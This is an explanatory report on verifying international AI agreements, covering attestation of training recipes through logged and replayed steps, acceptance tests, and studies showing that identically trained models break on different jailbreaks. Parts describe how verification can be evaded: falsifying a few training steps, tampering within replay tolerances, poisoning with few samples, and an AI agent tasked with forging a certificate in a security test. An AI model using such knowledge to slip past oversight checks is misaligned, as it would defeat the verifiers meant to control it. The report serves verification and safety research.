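# AI certification that requires both an attested training recipe and a passed test of each model

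## The two conditions for a certificate

When two states agree on how to train powerful AI models, each needs a way to check that the other is keeping the agreement. In one design, a state may deploy a powerful model only if the model has a certificate, which requires both of two conditions. The state that trained the model must prove that it followed a training procedure both sides had agreed on, and the finished model must then pass checks that the other side runs.

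The design suits states that do not trust each other. Two rivals with large AI programmes might both believe that a badly trained model could cause a catastrophe, while each suspects the other of being willing to skip safety work to get ahead. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) ask readers to picture the US and Chinese governments checking each other under a bilateral agreement, with any attempt to cheat backed by the full resources of a state.

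Spying helps only a little here. Satellite images can reveal a data centre, but Harack, Trager and colleagues point out in *Verification for International AI Governance* that one state has no reliable way to learn in detail what another state's computers are doing. The inspected state therefore has to help prove its own compliance. Where an agreement binds both states, each proves its own compliance and checks the other's. In a loose precedent from the Cold War, new ways of verifying missiles widened the range of politically realistic arms control deals and eventually made possible the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987.

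### Recipe, run and test

An AI model is a very large file of numbers called weights, and training is the long computation that sets them. The developer trains the model, and the verifier checks it on behalf of the other side.

A recipe is the agreed training procedure. It consists of the rules for choosing data, the code and its settings, the steps of safety training, and the internal tests the developer must carry out during training. A run is one complete execution of a recipe and produces one set of weights. Attestation is evidence that a particular run followed the recipe, in a form the verifier can check. It might come from tamper-proof logs, or the verifier might repeat parts of the training and compare the results. If the attestation passes the verifier's check, the run is compliant, regardless of what the resulting model is like.

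An acceptance test is a set of checks that the verifier runs or controls on one finished model before certifying it. Its pass criterion is a rule, fixed in advance, for deciding from the results whether the model passes.

Attestation provides process evidence, which is about how the model was made. The acceptance test provides outcome evidence, which is about how the finished model behaves or what it contains. For a bridge, the welding records would be process evidence, and the results of parking loaded lorries on it would be outcome evidence.

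The certificate is the verifier's signed statement that a particular set of weights came from a compliant training run and met the pass criterion. It covers only those weights, so a developer who trains the model further needs a new certificate.

### The life of a certificate

Suppose State A wants to train a model and State B is the verifier. Before training begins, the two states agree on the recipe and the pass criterion. State A may want to keep some of the ingredients secret, especially its training data, so it publishes a commitment to them. A commitment is a short cryptographic fingerprint that is computed from a file and fixes its contents without revealing them. Changing a single character of the file changes the fingerprint, and a sound fingerprinting method makes it infeasible to construct a second file that matches, so State A cannot swap in different data later.

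State A then carries out the run and gathers the attestation during it, since a record written afterwards would prove little. When the run ends, State A publishes a second commitment, to the final weights. The attestation must show that the run produced those weights. Otherwise, State A could honestly attest one run and then submit a different model for testing.

State B draws the test only after State A has fixed the model's weights, using a random procedure that neither side controls to pick checks from a larger pool. If State A saw the checks earlier, it could train the model to pass them.

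Scher and Thiergart list three difficulties in testing a rival's model: making sure the verifier has the right model, keeping the process secure for both parties, and having evaluations that work. For the first two, they suggest trusted execution environments, protected areas of a chip that could run only code both sides have approved while hiding each side's secrets from the other. The same hardware could confirm that the weights under test match the weights from training or deployment, but it would not improve the evaluations.

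State B applies the pass criterion, which both states fixed before either had seen a score, and issues or refuses the certificate. If State A gets the certificate, it deploys the model, and State B keeps checking that the copies in use carry the certified fingerprint. This checking is difficult because State B has to know about every copy. Scher and Thiergart consider it promising to keep the weights permanently inside a closely monitored data centre.

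The same fingerprint must appear at the end of the attested run, in the test, and in deployment. If the fingerprints don't all match, State A may have proved true claims about two different models.

### Four possible results

State B never directly observes whether State A is honest or the model is safe. It relies on an attestation and a set of test results, and it can misread either. Combining the two gives four cases.

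| | The model passes the acceptance test | The model fails the acceptance test |
|---|---|---|
| **The run followed the recipe** | State B issues the certificate. The danger that remains is a false pass, an unsafe model that gets through the test. | No certificate. State A broke no rule, yet State B has grounds to think the model unsafe. |
| **The run departed from the recipe, or State A cannot show that it did not** | No certificate. The model may be harmless, but State B does not know how State A made it, or whether State A trained it for the test. | No certificate. Both kinds of evidence count against the model, and State B has a possible breach to investigate. |

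The scheme certifies a model only if its training recipe is attested and it passes the test. It refuses a model that passes without an attested recipe, even if State A argues that results are what count and that its engineers found a better method. A test samples a limited number of situations, and a developer free to train however it likes can train the model specifically for those situations. If a pass excused any departure from the recipe, neither state would have much reason to follow it, and the agreement would in effect cover only tests. The rule is hard on an honest developer that loses its logs, but State B cannot tell a lost log from a hidden one, so it has to treat them alike.

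The top right cell, where the developer followed the recipe but the model failed its test, is the hard one. Scher and Thiergart describe verification mechanisms as ways for one party to gain confidence that another is following the rules, typically by detecting violations, but here there is no violation to detect. The recipe may never have been good enough, in which case both states share the blame for agreeing to it. This run may have turned out badly where another would have turned out well, because separate runs of one recipe can produce models that behave differently (run-to-run variation). Or the model may be safe and the test mistaken, which is a false fail.

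If a model has a clean attestation but fails the acceptance test, State A, which paid for the training run and kept every rule, will be inclined to believe the test result is wrong. It will also notice that State B, the rival refusing the certificate, gains from the refusal. State B cannot certify the model on the attestation alone, because the test would then have no force. If the agreement doesn't cover this case, the two states will have to argue it out afterward while an expensive model sits unused.

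### How things stand in December 2026

Probably no international agreement works this way yet. A training recipe amounts to a set of rules on data-centre computation. Harack and colleagues, who sorted possible AI agreements by how well states could verify them, judged that such rules can't be verified with present means but could be after five years of serious effort. One route they describe would require states to install special-purpose verification hardware in data centres and to build another data centre, verified by both sides, for computations that protect each side's secrets. Diplomacy between the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, is at a much earlier stage. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, mentions in a footnote to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the White House has taken steps to establish an incident-reporting hotline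 with China.

The closest published sketch of a two-condition scheme is an appendix to Scher and Thiergart's report. The appendix is about safety cases, in which a developer makes a structured argument, before building and deploying an AI system, that the system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The developer might argue that the system is too weak to cause one, that the controls around it would prevent one, that it will behave well even though it could do great harm, or that trustworthy AI advisers judge it safe.

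In the sketch, the developer submits a case to an international body, which approves or rejects it. The case includes a plan that specifies the model's architecture, its training data, the evaluations the developer will run during training, the filters that will screen the model's outputs in deployment, and the model's intended uses. After approval, the developer might stray from the plan because following it may be technically difficult or expensive, or because it rules out other lucrative uses. For example, a system approved only for AI research could not be used to run a pharmaceutical company.

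To catch departures from the declared training process, Scher and Thiergart propose that the verifier re-run part of the computation and check that it matches. The verifier could also re-run evaluations, or authenticate them with trusted execution environments. For experiments that the developer cites as support, they suggest re-running them or keeping a log secured against tampering. They acknowledge that most of this technology is immature. Existing chips may have vulnerabilities that make them unsuitable, and states that needed verification soon would probably have to let foreign inspectors read the code. They also note that no check on a declared run can rule out that a state is training another model elsewhere.

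Partial re-running serves as attestation in this sketch. The authenticated evaluations come close to an acceptance test, but they belong to the developer's own plan, and authentication shows that a reported score is accurate and comes from the actual model. In an acceptance test, the verifier controls the checks, and a fail blocks the model even if the developer followed the plan faithfully. The sketch has no rule for a developer who does everything the approved case demands and still ends up with a bad model.

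Scher and Thiergart think that, with the right technology, verifiers would probably succeed in establishing that developers follow their safety cases, but that somebody still has to make the cases good enough that following them leaves little risk. A verifier can confirm that a developer followed every step of a training recipe even if the recipe is poor. The same worry shaped the rest of their report, which uses limits on training computation as a stand-in for international approval of safety cases. They thought ideal coordination might rest on such approval, but found the field's understanding of AI safety too undeveloped to discuss that goal properly.

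US domestic proposals are more concrete, though none is law. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that federal legislation has largely stalled, but that this could change when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January. Amodei's essay, published on 30 November, outlines five principles for such legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in AI companies, speed limits to prevent AI systems from fully automating their own improvement, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. The testing principle calls for outcome evidence. Embedded evaluators, who would have employee-like access under Amodei's earlier plan, could also gather process evidence by watching a training run in progress. The five principles do not include an agreed training recipe.

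*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills that were under consideration in early December. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations of advanced AI, and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced on 3 December, leans towards outcome evidence. A developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model, and independent organisations would do the verification.

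The FRONTIER Act leans towards assessing process. Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, described the bill before its recent revision. Licensed outside organisations would judge whether a very large developer's safety framework is adequate when the developer follows it properly. This is a looser check than whether a given training run followed a given recipe. The revised bill still relies on independent verifiers and sets no binding federal safety standards.

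The SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft, contains elements of both conditions. Government evaluators inside the companies would test models against government safety standards before any deployment, including internal deployment. For the development process, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Congresswoman Sara Jacobs's office, lists mandatory safety frameworks. Hashim and colleagues add that a federal AI agency could limit the inputs to frontier development and require a set level of human oversight. Most of these measures would take effect only after 18 months.

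According to these accounts, none of the three would require a developer to prove that a particular set of weights came from an agreed recipe. A government may not need this proof from companies under its own law, since it can send its own staff into their buildings.

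## What attestation of the training recipe can show

Training changes a model's weights in many small steps. Each step takes the current weights, a batch of training data and the optimizer state (running totals that govern how far each weight moves), and computes new weights and a new optimizer state:

(θᵢ₊₁, sᵢ₊₁) = f(θᵢ, sᵢ, dᵢ)

Each training step runs the training code, with its settings, on a batch of data to update the weights and the optimizer state. A large run may take a hundred thousand steps or more. If the run began from the agreed weights, and every step applied the agreed code to the agreed data, then the final weights came from the recipe. Repeating the whole run would take the verifier too much compute, but it can check a random sample of steps.

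### Commit, log, check

Before training, the developer publishes commitments to the data, the code and the starting weights. A Merkle tree lets the developer prove later that a single batch belongs to a huge dataset without handing over the rest, which one plain fingerprint of the whole dataset would not allow. The developer cuts the dataset into pieces, fingerprints each piece, then fingerprints the fingerprints in pairs until only one remains, and publishes that one. To prove that a piece belongs to the dataset, the developer reveals the piece and one fingerprint from each level of the tree, about 30 for a dataset of a billion pieces.

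The code needs a size limit as well as a commitment, because a developer could otherwise hide training text inside it. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026), a system for certifying training runs, measures the size of the committed program for this reason.

For each training step, the developer logs fingerprints of the batch and of the weights and optimizer state before and after the step. Each entry also includes a fingerprint of the previous entry, so if someone later changed an entry, it would no longer match the fingerprint in the next one. The weights after step 500 must match the weights before step 501, so an unlogged update between the two steps would show up as a mismatch. Fingerprinting billions of weights at every step would be slow, so Liu and Sharma first multiply each weight matrix by a fixed set of random directions and fingerprint the much smaller result.

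The verifier then picks steps to check, and the developer must not be able to predict which. In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, a June 2026 blueprint by Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, the verifier draws a random seed before training and publishes only a commitment to it. After the log is complete and the verifier has signed its last entry, it reveals the seed, which determines the steps to check. This prevents the developer from confining its cheating to unchecked steps and the verifier from choosing steps after reading the log. Liu and Sharma's system makes the choice immediately after each step, using the log entries mixed with secret material. An abandoned run counts as a failed one, because a developer free to restart could keep trying until the checks missed its cheating.

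For each chosen step, the developer supplies the input weights, optimizer state and batch. The verifier checks that they match the logged fingerprints, and either the developer or the verifier recomputes the step and compares the result with the log. A developer that wants to keep its weights and data secret can instead supply a zero-knowledge proof, a short file that lets the verifier check that the computation was correct without seeing its inputs.

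The developer has to keep enough material for the verifier to check any step it chooses. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that one copy of the weights of a model with 405 billion weights takes up about 810 gigabytes, so saving a copy at every step would require 81 terabytes for 100 steps and 81,000 terabytes for 100,000 steps. The developer can instead save occasional copies and recompute the steps between them, or the two sides can carry out the checks during the run, before the developer deletes anything. If the developer cannot produce the material for a chosen step, the verifier rejects the run rather than picking another step.

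### The chance of catching false steps

Suppose the verifier checks each step independently with probability p, and a check always exposes a false step. One false step escapes with probability 1 − p. If the developer falsified k steps, all of them escape with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If the verifier checks each step with probability p = 0.001 and the developer falsified k = 3,000 steps, the chance that every false step escapes is 0.999^3,000, or about 0.05, so the verifier catches the developer about 95% of the time. In a run of a million steps, the verifier would check only about a thousand, and the false steps would make up 0.3% of the run.

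The result depends almost entirely on pk, the number of false steps the verifier can expect to check. When pk is 3, the chance of detection is about 95%, whatever the length of the run. If the developer falsifies only ten steps, a verifier who checks the same 0.1% of steps (p = 0.001) catches it about 1% of the time, and would have to check 26% of all steps for a 95% chance. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues acknowledge this limit. If the verifier checks 1,000 steps and 1% of the run is false, the developer escapes detection with a probability of about 4 in 100,000, but a single false step in a run of 100,000 would escape 99% of the time.

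Passing random checks is therefore strong evidence against large departures from the recipe, such as skipping a phase of safety training or using a different dataset, but weak evidence against a few doctored steps, which may be enough to do harm. Liu and Sharma cite Souly and colleagues (2025), who found that poisoning a language model takes a nearly constant number of bad samples, so a cheat does not have to falsify more steps in a longer run. In their own experiments, Liu and Sharma checked 1% of steps and almost always caught tampering at the rates that earlier work had found effective. But they spread the tampering evenly over the run, which maximises the number of false steps.

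The formula also assumes that the check catches every falsified step it replays. Liu and Sharma's replay compares the full optimizer state, but for the weights it compares only the compact fingerprint and one weight chosen at random. A change that left the fingerprint intact would go undetected unless it altered the chosen weight. If it altered a fraction g of the weights, the chance of detection in this worst case would fall to 1 − (1 − pg)^k. With p = 0.01 and g = 0.1, the developer would have to falsify about 3,000 steps, rather than 300, before the verifier had a 95% chance of catching it. Liu and Sharma tried to craft such changes on a model with 100 million weights, and the fingerprint detected every one that meaningfully altered the model's output.

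### Why replay needs exact arithmetic

A replay helps only if repeating the training honestly gives the same result, and ordinary training on GPUs (the chips that do most AI computation) does not guarantee this. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. Adding the two 4s first gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. A GPU splits long sums among many threads that finish in varying order, so the results of two honest runs may differ. Even if they differ only in the last bit, their fingerprints will be completely different.

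The remedy is to add the numbers in every sum in a fixed order, which slows the computation because the chip can no longer use whichever order is fastest. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues measured the slowdown on a 7-billion-weight Llama model with eight H100 GPUs. Training slowed by 1.6% on sequences of 2,048 tokens (word fragments), 3.9% on 4,096 and 8.2% on 8,192. Most of the slowdown came from attention, the part of the model that relates tokens to one another. *DASH* (2026) offers a better schedule for attention, which Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues report makes the deterministic version 1.28 times as fast.

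These measurements cover only one way of dividing a model among chips. Large runs often also split individual layers across the chips in a machine, and in that case the available deterministic settings lost 64% to 89% of communication bandwidth. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose custom software to avoid the loss but have not built it. Industry may develop such software for its own reasons. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), which describes a leading Chinese model, reports bit-exact software for pretraining, post-training and inference with minimal loss of performance. The model's developers wanted it mainly for debugging and stability.

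Different makes of GPU add numbers in different patterns, so fixing the order on one type of chip does not make its results match those from other types. A verifier therefore generally needs the same hardware as the developer or an exact description of how that hardware rounds. Hardware faults can also cause mismatches. From published fault rates, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that a run on the scale of the largest Llama model would have between 100 and 1,000 silent errors, each indistinguishable on its own from deliberate tampering. If each error affected a separate step, a verifier checking one step in a thousand would have between a 10% and a 63% chance of finding a false step in a run with no tampering. The two states would need to agree on a rule for isolated mismatches before training began.

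A verifier can also accept small differences. In *OVIG*, Su, Yao and colleagues (2026) run the declared training on several types of GPU and measure how far the gradients (the directions in which a step pushes the weights) drift apart. The verifier rejects only larger differences. With fixed training settings, this rejected fewer than 0.5% of honest training intervals. Any tolerance leaves some room to cheat. In their tests, however, a targeted manipulation of a small language model, Qwen3-4B, never succeeded when it had to stay within the tolerance, compared with 86% of the time with no check. The same tolerance might not work after a large change in the model, the training method or the hardware.

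### Three ways to run the checks

*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia and colleagues, 2021) has the developer save the model's weights at intervals during training, so that a verifier can replay selected stretches and check whether the resulting weights are close enough to the saved ones. Su and colleagues found that this tolerance was too loose over long stretches. With 2,000 steps between saved copies, their manipulation of Qwen3-4B passed every time. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) proposed a method that needs less computation, which uses a model's tendency to briefly memorise recent data as evidence of what it was trained on. Liu and Sharma object that evidence of training on the declared data does not rule out training on undeclared data as well. *SciCheck* (2026) combines similar statistical tests with spot-checks of committed weights, because a forger can pass the statistical tests.

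Cryptographic proofs of training have been exact but very slow. Liang, Guo and colleagues (*zkLLMPoT*, 2026) cite an earlier system that took about 15 minutes to prove one training step of VGG-11, a small image model. They judge that proving the full training process would take too much computation for large language models, and instead prove how a committed model scores on text the verifier chooses, which is evidence about the outcome of training.

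Three approaches now look most relevant to an agreement between states. The first is replay in a data centre that both sides trust, which would extend the partial re-running that Scher and Thiergart proposed. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes small clusters of chips under joint physical security, where the two sides could re-run declared work without the developer's secrets leaving the building. The verifier would not have to trust the developer's machines, and neither side would need new cryptography. But somebody still has to build the clusters, and Baker and colleagues list the detection of code and data designed to fool a partial replay as an unsolved problem.

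Su and colleagues provide the closest measurement of how much computation replay adds. They fine-tuned 24.9 million of Qwen3-4B's weights, and a committee of five replayed samples of the run. Checking 5% of the run added 14.3% to the total computation, and checking 1% added about 3%. They modelled these figures for a million-step run, using component times measured on one machine. Their scheme can rely on light checking partly because a contractor caught cheating loses a cash deposit, which would hardly restrain a state.

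Training Witnesses, the second approach, runs the replays on the developer's own machines. A sealed program on those machines selects steps, oversees the replays and signs the log, which the verifier can later check with little work. The system is secure only if the developer cannot alter or imitate the sealed program. Liu and Sharma tested it on models of 100 million to 2 billion weights. They also gave an AI agent, Kimi K3, eight hours to forge a certificate. It failed, but a state with physical control of the machines could spend years trying, and Liu and Sharma did not commission a professional security audit. They describe a version that uses cryptographic proof instead of the sealed program, but chose the sealed program because it is faster.

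The blueprint by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues is the third approach and protects secrets best. The developer recomputes a chosen step on its own GPUs and proves that randomly sampled numbers in each large calculation are correct. With 4,605 samples, an error affecting at least 1% of the numbers goes undetected with a probability of about 10⁻²⁰. The verifier sees neither the weights nor the model's architecture. The verifier also attaches devices to the network that fingerprint the traffic between machines, so that the developer cannot invent a consistent log for training that never took place.

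Proving one complete training step of a model with 405 billion weights would take an estimated seven hours on 1,024 GPUs and cost about $14,000. The proposed audit therefore consists mostly of smaller proofs, and would cost an estimated $326,000 in total for a $100 million training run.

| Approach | Largest test | Cost to the run | What the verifier must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay in a shared data centre | None at large scale. Su and colleagues fine-tuned 24.9 million weights | 14.3% more computation with 5% checked (component times measured, full run modelled) | The jointly secured building and its chips |
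| Training Witnesses | 2.02 billion weights on two GPUs | At most 1.19 times the time and 1.11 times the memory, with 1% checked (measured) | A sealed program on the developer's machines |
| Zero-knowledge blueprint | No complete system. Determinism tested at 7 billion weights | 1.6–8.2% for determinism (measured at 7 billion), about 2–10% in total (estimated at 405 billion) | The network devices and the cryptography |

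The claim in the blueprint's title that this is "possible" rests largely on estimates. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect a deployable proof of concept to take about 36 months. Nobody has yet produced a zero-knowledge proof of backpropagation (the part of a training step that calculates how to change the weights) for a full language model in the arithmetic GPUs use. The team calls producing one its riskiest milestone, and failure would force a redesign.

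The design also covers only the pretraining of dense models, which use all their weights on every token. Several of the largest models, including DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, use only a fraction of their weights on each token. Which weights they use depends on the data, and the protocol cannot yet handle that.

### How much of safety training is within reach

Pretraining teaches a model to predict text. Most of a safety recipe concerns post-training, the stage in which the developer shapes the model's behaviour. Some post-training is fine-tuning on a fixed set of examples, which resembles pretraining closely enough for the same attestation methods to work. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes zero-knowledge proofs for fine-tuning that adjusts only a small set of weights. A swapped example, a skipped update or a changed setting would make the proof fail. Another system, VeriLoRA,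 has proved single steps of such fine-tuning on a model with 13 billion weights, taking about 250 seconds per step.

Reinforcement learning is harder to attest because the model writes its own training data during training, so the developer can't commit to that data in advance. The model writes answers, a scoring rule or a second model grades them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The developer can still commit to the questions, the scoring method, the sampling settings and the random seeds. With exact arithmetic, these determine every answer, so the verifier can regenerate a sample of them. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list the extension to reinforcement learning among their open problems. If a trained model does the grading, its own training run must be attested too.

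They recommend starting with mathematics and coding tasks, where a simple program can check the answer. Safety training seldom has such a clear test, because deciding whether an answer was honest, or whether the model should have refused, usually takes a person or another model. A verifier cannot replay a human judgment. The developer can commit to the ratings as data, but attestation would then show only that it used those ratings, not how carefully the raters worked.

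Regenerating answers also requires the software that produces them to be deterministic. This software groups requests into batches and may add numbers in a different order when the batch changes. The overhead of preventing this has fallen quickly. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), the company Thinking Machines Lab obtained identical answers across 1,000 repeats in September 2025, but lost about 61.5% of throughput. The developers of SGLang, a program for running language models, then cut the overhead to about 34%.

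*Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) made the software that generates answers match, bit for bit, the software that trains on them. By November 2026, *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) had achieved such a match at 1.03 times the normal generation time per token. Developers have reason to want this even without certification, because small mismatches can destabilize reinforcement learning. In Xin and colleagues' experiment, the ordinary run collapsed while the matched run stayed stable.

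Attestation requires exact replay, but exact replay doesn't prove where a record came from. *Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026) presents a chained log of reinforcement learning that covers every update and every response from the model's environment. An intact log and a successful replay of the environment show that nobody altered the record afterwards, but not that the claimed training procedure produced it, because replaying the environment does not certify the training settings, the optimizer or the random state. To show that, a verifier would also have to recompute the updates.

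None of these works attests a complete reinforcement-learning run on a large model. If two states had to issue a certificate today, they could attest fine-tuning on fixed examples, at least at small scale. They would have to accept much of the remaining safety training without verification or have inspectors observe it in person.

Attestation can also verify only part of the internal testing that a recipe requires. Liu and Sharma's system can log the questions a developer put to its model and the model's answers, but it does not verify the scoring.

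### Which claims attestation supports

Attestation supports five claims about a training run if the log is complete, the random checks succeed and the method's trust assumptions hold. Each claim allows for a small number of false steps, because sampling can miss them.

- The developer trained on the committed data. Liu and Sharma's log also lets a verifier ask whether the run used a particular passage, though only for exact matches. For broader rules, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest running a public classifier on a random sample of the data to estimate how much of it falls into a forbidden category.
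- The developer used the committed code and settings.
- The run carried out the logged steps in order, without skipping any.
- The run produced these final weights. Tying them to the copies under test and in deployment takes further checks at those stages.
- Nothing undeclared entered the model between the first step and the last.

The last claim depends on the starting weights, which could carry the effects of earlier, undeclared training. The recipe has to specify how to generate them, or the verifier needs an attestation of the run that produced them. The claim also covers only the attested run. Baker and colleagues leave the search for undeclared training elsewhere to sensors, intelligence agencies and whistleblowers.

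Knowing these things is useful partly because a test of the finished model can miss them. Su and colleagues tampered with the training of two models to change ten chosen answers in each. All ten answers changed in both models, while overall accuracy moved by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

Attestation does not constrain any choice that the rules leave to the developer, such as the random seed or the order of the data. It also cannot show that the recipe is good. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues say that their proof shows conformance to a declared procedure and that the verifier never measures how well the model performs on new data.

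Attestation cannot show that the model is safe. Replaying sampled training steps confirms that the developer computed them correctly, but a correct computation can still produce a dangerous model.

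## Why a followed recipe does not settle how the model behaves

A training run that follows the recipe can still produce a dangerous model, either because the recipe is flawed, which would affect every model made with it, or because of bad luck in that one run.

The case for testing every model has four steps:

1. A recipe leaves some things to chance, so it fixes a range of possible models and not a single model.
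2. The range can straddle the pass line, so that some of its models would deserve a certificate and others would not.
3. Attestation shows that a run followed the recipe. Since that is true of every model in the range, it cannot show where in the range one model lies.
4. The verifier therefore has to test each model.

The step about attestation follows almost directly from the definition of a compliant run. Experiments are needed to determine whether recipes produce a range of models and whether that range is wide enough to matter.

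### One recipe, many possible models

Chance enters training through the random seed, a number the software uses to generate the starting weights and the order of the data, and through rounding differences in ordinary GPU arithmetic. Two states could remove both sources of chance by fixing the seed and requiring the exact arithmetic that replay depends on. Every repeat of the run would then produce the same weights. But fixing the seed only selects one of the models the recipe could produce, and neither state would know what that model is like until the run had finished.

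Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, measured how much the models in such a range can differ. A jailbreak is a prompt designed to make a model comply with a harmful request it should refuse. The researchers started with 75 models from DataDecide, a public collection of models pretrained on 25 different bodies of text, with three seeds for each. Each model has 1 billion weights. The team gave each one the same safety training twice, changing only the order of the examples, which produced 150 models. They then tested every model 20 times on each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts and had another model judge which answers were refusals.

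This gives each model a failure rate on each prompt, and the correlation between two models' failure rates shows how much they tend to fail on the same prompts. A correlation of 1 would mean that the rates rise and fall together perfectly across prompts. Because 20 answers give only a rough estimate of a failure rate, Chang and colleagues divided each raw correlation by √(ρₐρ_b), where ρₐ and ρ_b measure how consistently each model scores when the test is repeated.

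Two models built on the same pretraining run, which Chang and colleagues call twins, correlated at 0.984 on average. Models that shared only a recipe correlated at 0.811, and models with different training data at 0.779. The order was the same for all 25 datasets. The drop in correlation from twins to models that shared only a recipe was 5.4 times as large as the further drop to models with different training data.

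Even 0.779 is a high correlation, but much of it has little to do with training, because almost any model refuses the plainest harmful requests and complies under the strongest attacks. To remove this shared part, Chang and colleagues used 1,212 prompts that each combine one of 300 harmful requests with one of 91 attack templates. They subtracted the effect of each template and each request, leaving only what was specific to each combination. On these prompts, this widened the gap between twins and models sharing only a recipe from 0.210 to 0.525.

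They also pretrained one of the models twice more from its original seed, with the same starting weights and the same data in the same order, so only the hardware, software and rounding could differ. Models from these three runs correlated at 0.844, not far above the 0.811 for separate seeds. The two new runs used the same machines but agreed with each other hardly better than with the original. Rounding differences alone were apparently enough to give the models noticeably different weaknesses, so fixing the seed in ordinary training does not determine which model results.

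An error in the automated judge could have inflated the agreement between twins, whose answers are often nearly identical. Two of the researchers therefore labelled 1,200 responses from four models by hand, without knowing which model had written them. The gap shrank from 0.203 to 0.156. A gap also remained when the team replaced the safety training data with a different public set.

### How wide the range is

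Two models could break on different prompts and still fail equally often, in which case a pass line based on the average failure rate would treat them alike. Chang and colleagues therefore looked at the average separately. A model's average failure rate can be written as

y = μ + u + v

where μ is the average for its recipe, u is the shift due to its pretraining run, and v is the shift due to the seed of its post-training. Across the 150 models, differences in μ accounted for 49% of the variance in y, differences in u for 32%, and differences in v for 19%. These shares are rough. The 95% interval for the recipe's share runs from 12% to 70%.

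The recipe's 49% share of the variation is not a good reason to rely on attestation, because it measures differences among 25 recipes. Two states that agree on one recipe have already removed those differences, and whatever variation remains among their compliant models comes from the other two sources. Chang and colleagues also gave every model the same kind of safety training. Recipes with different safety training might account for a larger share. That would be a reason to choose the recipe carefully, but it would not narrow the range of models that the chosen recipe produces.

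In percentage points, a single model typically lay 3.44 points from its recipe's average. The averages of the 25 recipes had a standard deviation of 3.5 points, so the luck of a run mattered about as much as the choice of data. When Chang and colleagues compared two recipes using one model from each, they got the order wrong 23.4% of the time. (The judge missed many refusals. It put the average failure rate at 52.8%, which an audit lowered to 27.8%, so the comparison between the two spreads is more reliable than the points themselves.)

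Suppose the jailbreak failure rates of models trained with a recipe are normally distributed, with a mean of 50% and a standard deviation of 3.44 percentage points. If the test allows a failure rate of up to 53%, about 19% of compliant runs will produce a model that fails the test, compared with only about 0.2% if the limit is 60%. A recipe with a wide margin can therefore make failed tests rare if the distribution is normal, but some results from larger models and from reinforcement learning suggest that it may not be.

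### Larger models and reinforcement learning

The obvious weakness of this evidence is that the largest models tested have only 1 billion weights, while Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimated the cost of their proofs for a model with 405 billion. Chang and colleagues repeated the comparison at 150 million and 300 million weights and found gaps of 0.204 and 0.211 between twins and models sharing only a recipe, against 0.171 at 1 billion. The gap was smallest in the largest models, but three sizes trained on one dataset are too few to show a trend. Repeating the comparison on much larger models would take a lot of computation. Chang and colleagues cite a project by Madaan and colleagues that pretrained ten models of 7 billion weights, each taking about 15,000 hours of GPU time.

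Fine-tuning is cheaper to repeat than pretraining. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on general question-and-answer data, using five random seeds for each combination of model and data. They counted how many of 440 unsafe requests each model fulfilled. In the most extreme case, the same setup with different seeds produced one Llama model that fulfilled 73% of the requests and another that fulfilled 82%. Some of this gap may come from the test, because the models' answers were partly random and even a single model's score changed when Fraser and colleagues repeated the test.

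In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned the largest models in this group of experiments, with 20 to 36 billion weights, to reason in Greek. They spent several weeks building new training sets because the scores were not improving. Then they retrained one configuration three times, changing only the random seed, and got 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 on a Greek reasoning test. The spread between these runs was larger than every effect of data or training method they had been trying to interpret. The low-scoring run also failed to give its answer in the requested format 41% of the time, compared with 10% and 3% for the others.

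Kirouane and Petrocheilos interpret this more as an occasional failure, with roughly one run in three landing about 8 points low, than as even variation around an average. Three runs are too few to establish such a rate, and the test measured accuracy, not safety. But if safety varied in the same way, a recipe's average and standard deviation would be poor guides to any one model, because most models would be fine and a few would be much worse. The seed did not affect every trait, since all three models reasoned in Greek when the question was in Greek.

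Reinforcement learning can make runs of the same recipe diverge even more sharply. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, trained very small models on text puzzles in which a familiar tool sometimes stops working and the player has to switch to another. The model makes a group of attempts at each puzzle, and training favours the attempts that scored above the group's average. If every attempt fails, none is above the average, and the model learns nothing from that group. A rare behaviour therefore spreads only if it happens to succeed often enough during the run.

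When switching was rare at the start, most runs learned it for all nine kinds of obstacle or for none. Of 210 runs, 138 learned it for none, 53 for all nine, and 19 for some. Two runs of the same configuration could differ, with one learning it for all nine and the other for none. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues could predict the odds before training from the number of groups in which the rare behaviour was likely to win at least once. One run in ten learned it with about 10 such groups, half with about 35, and nine in ten with about 80.

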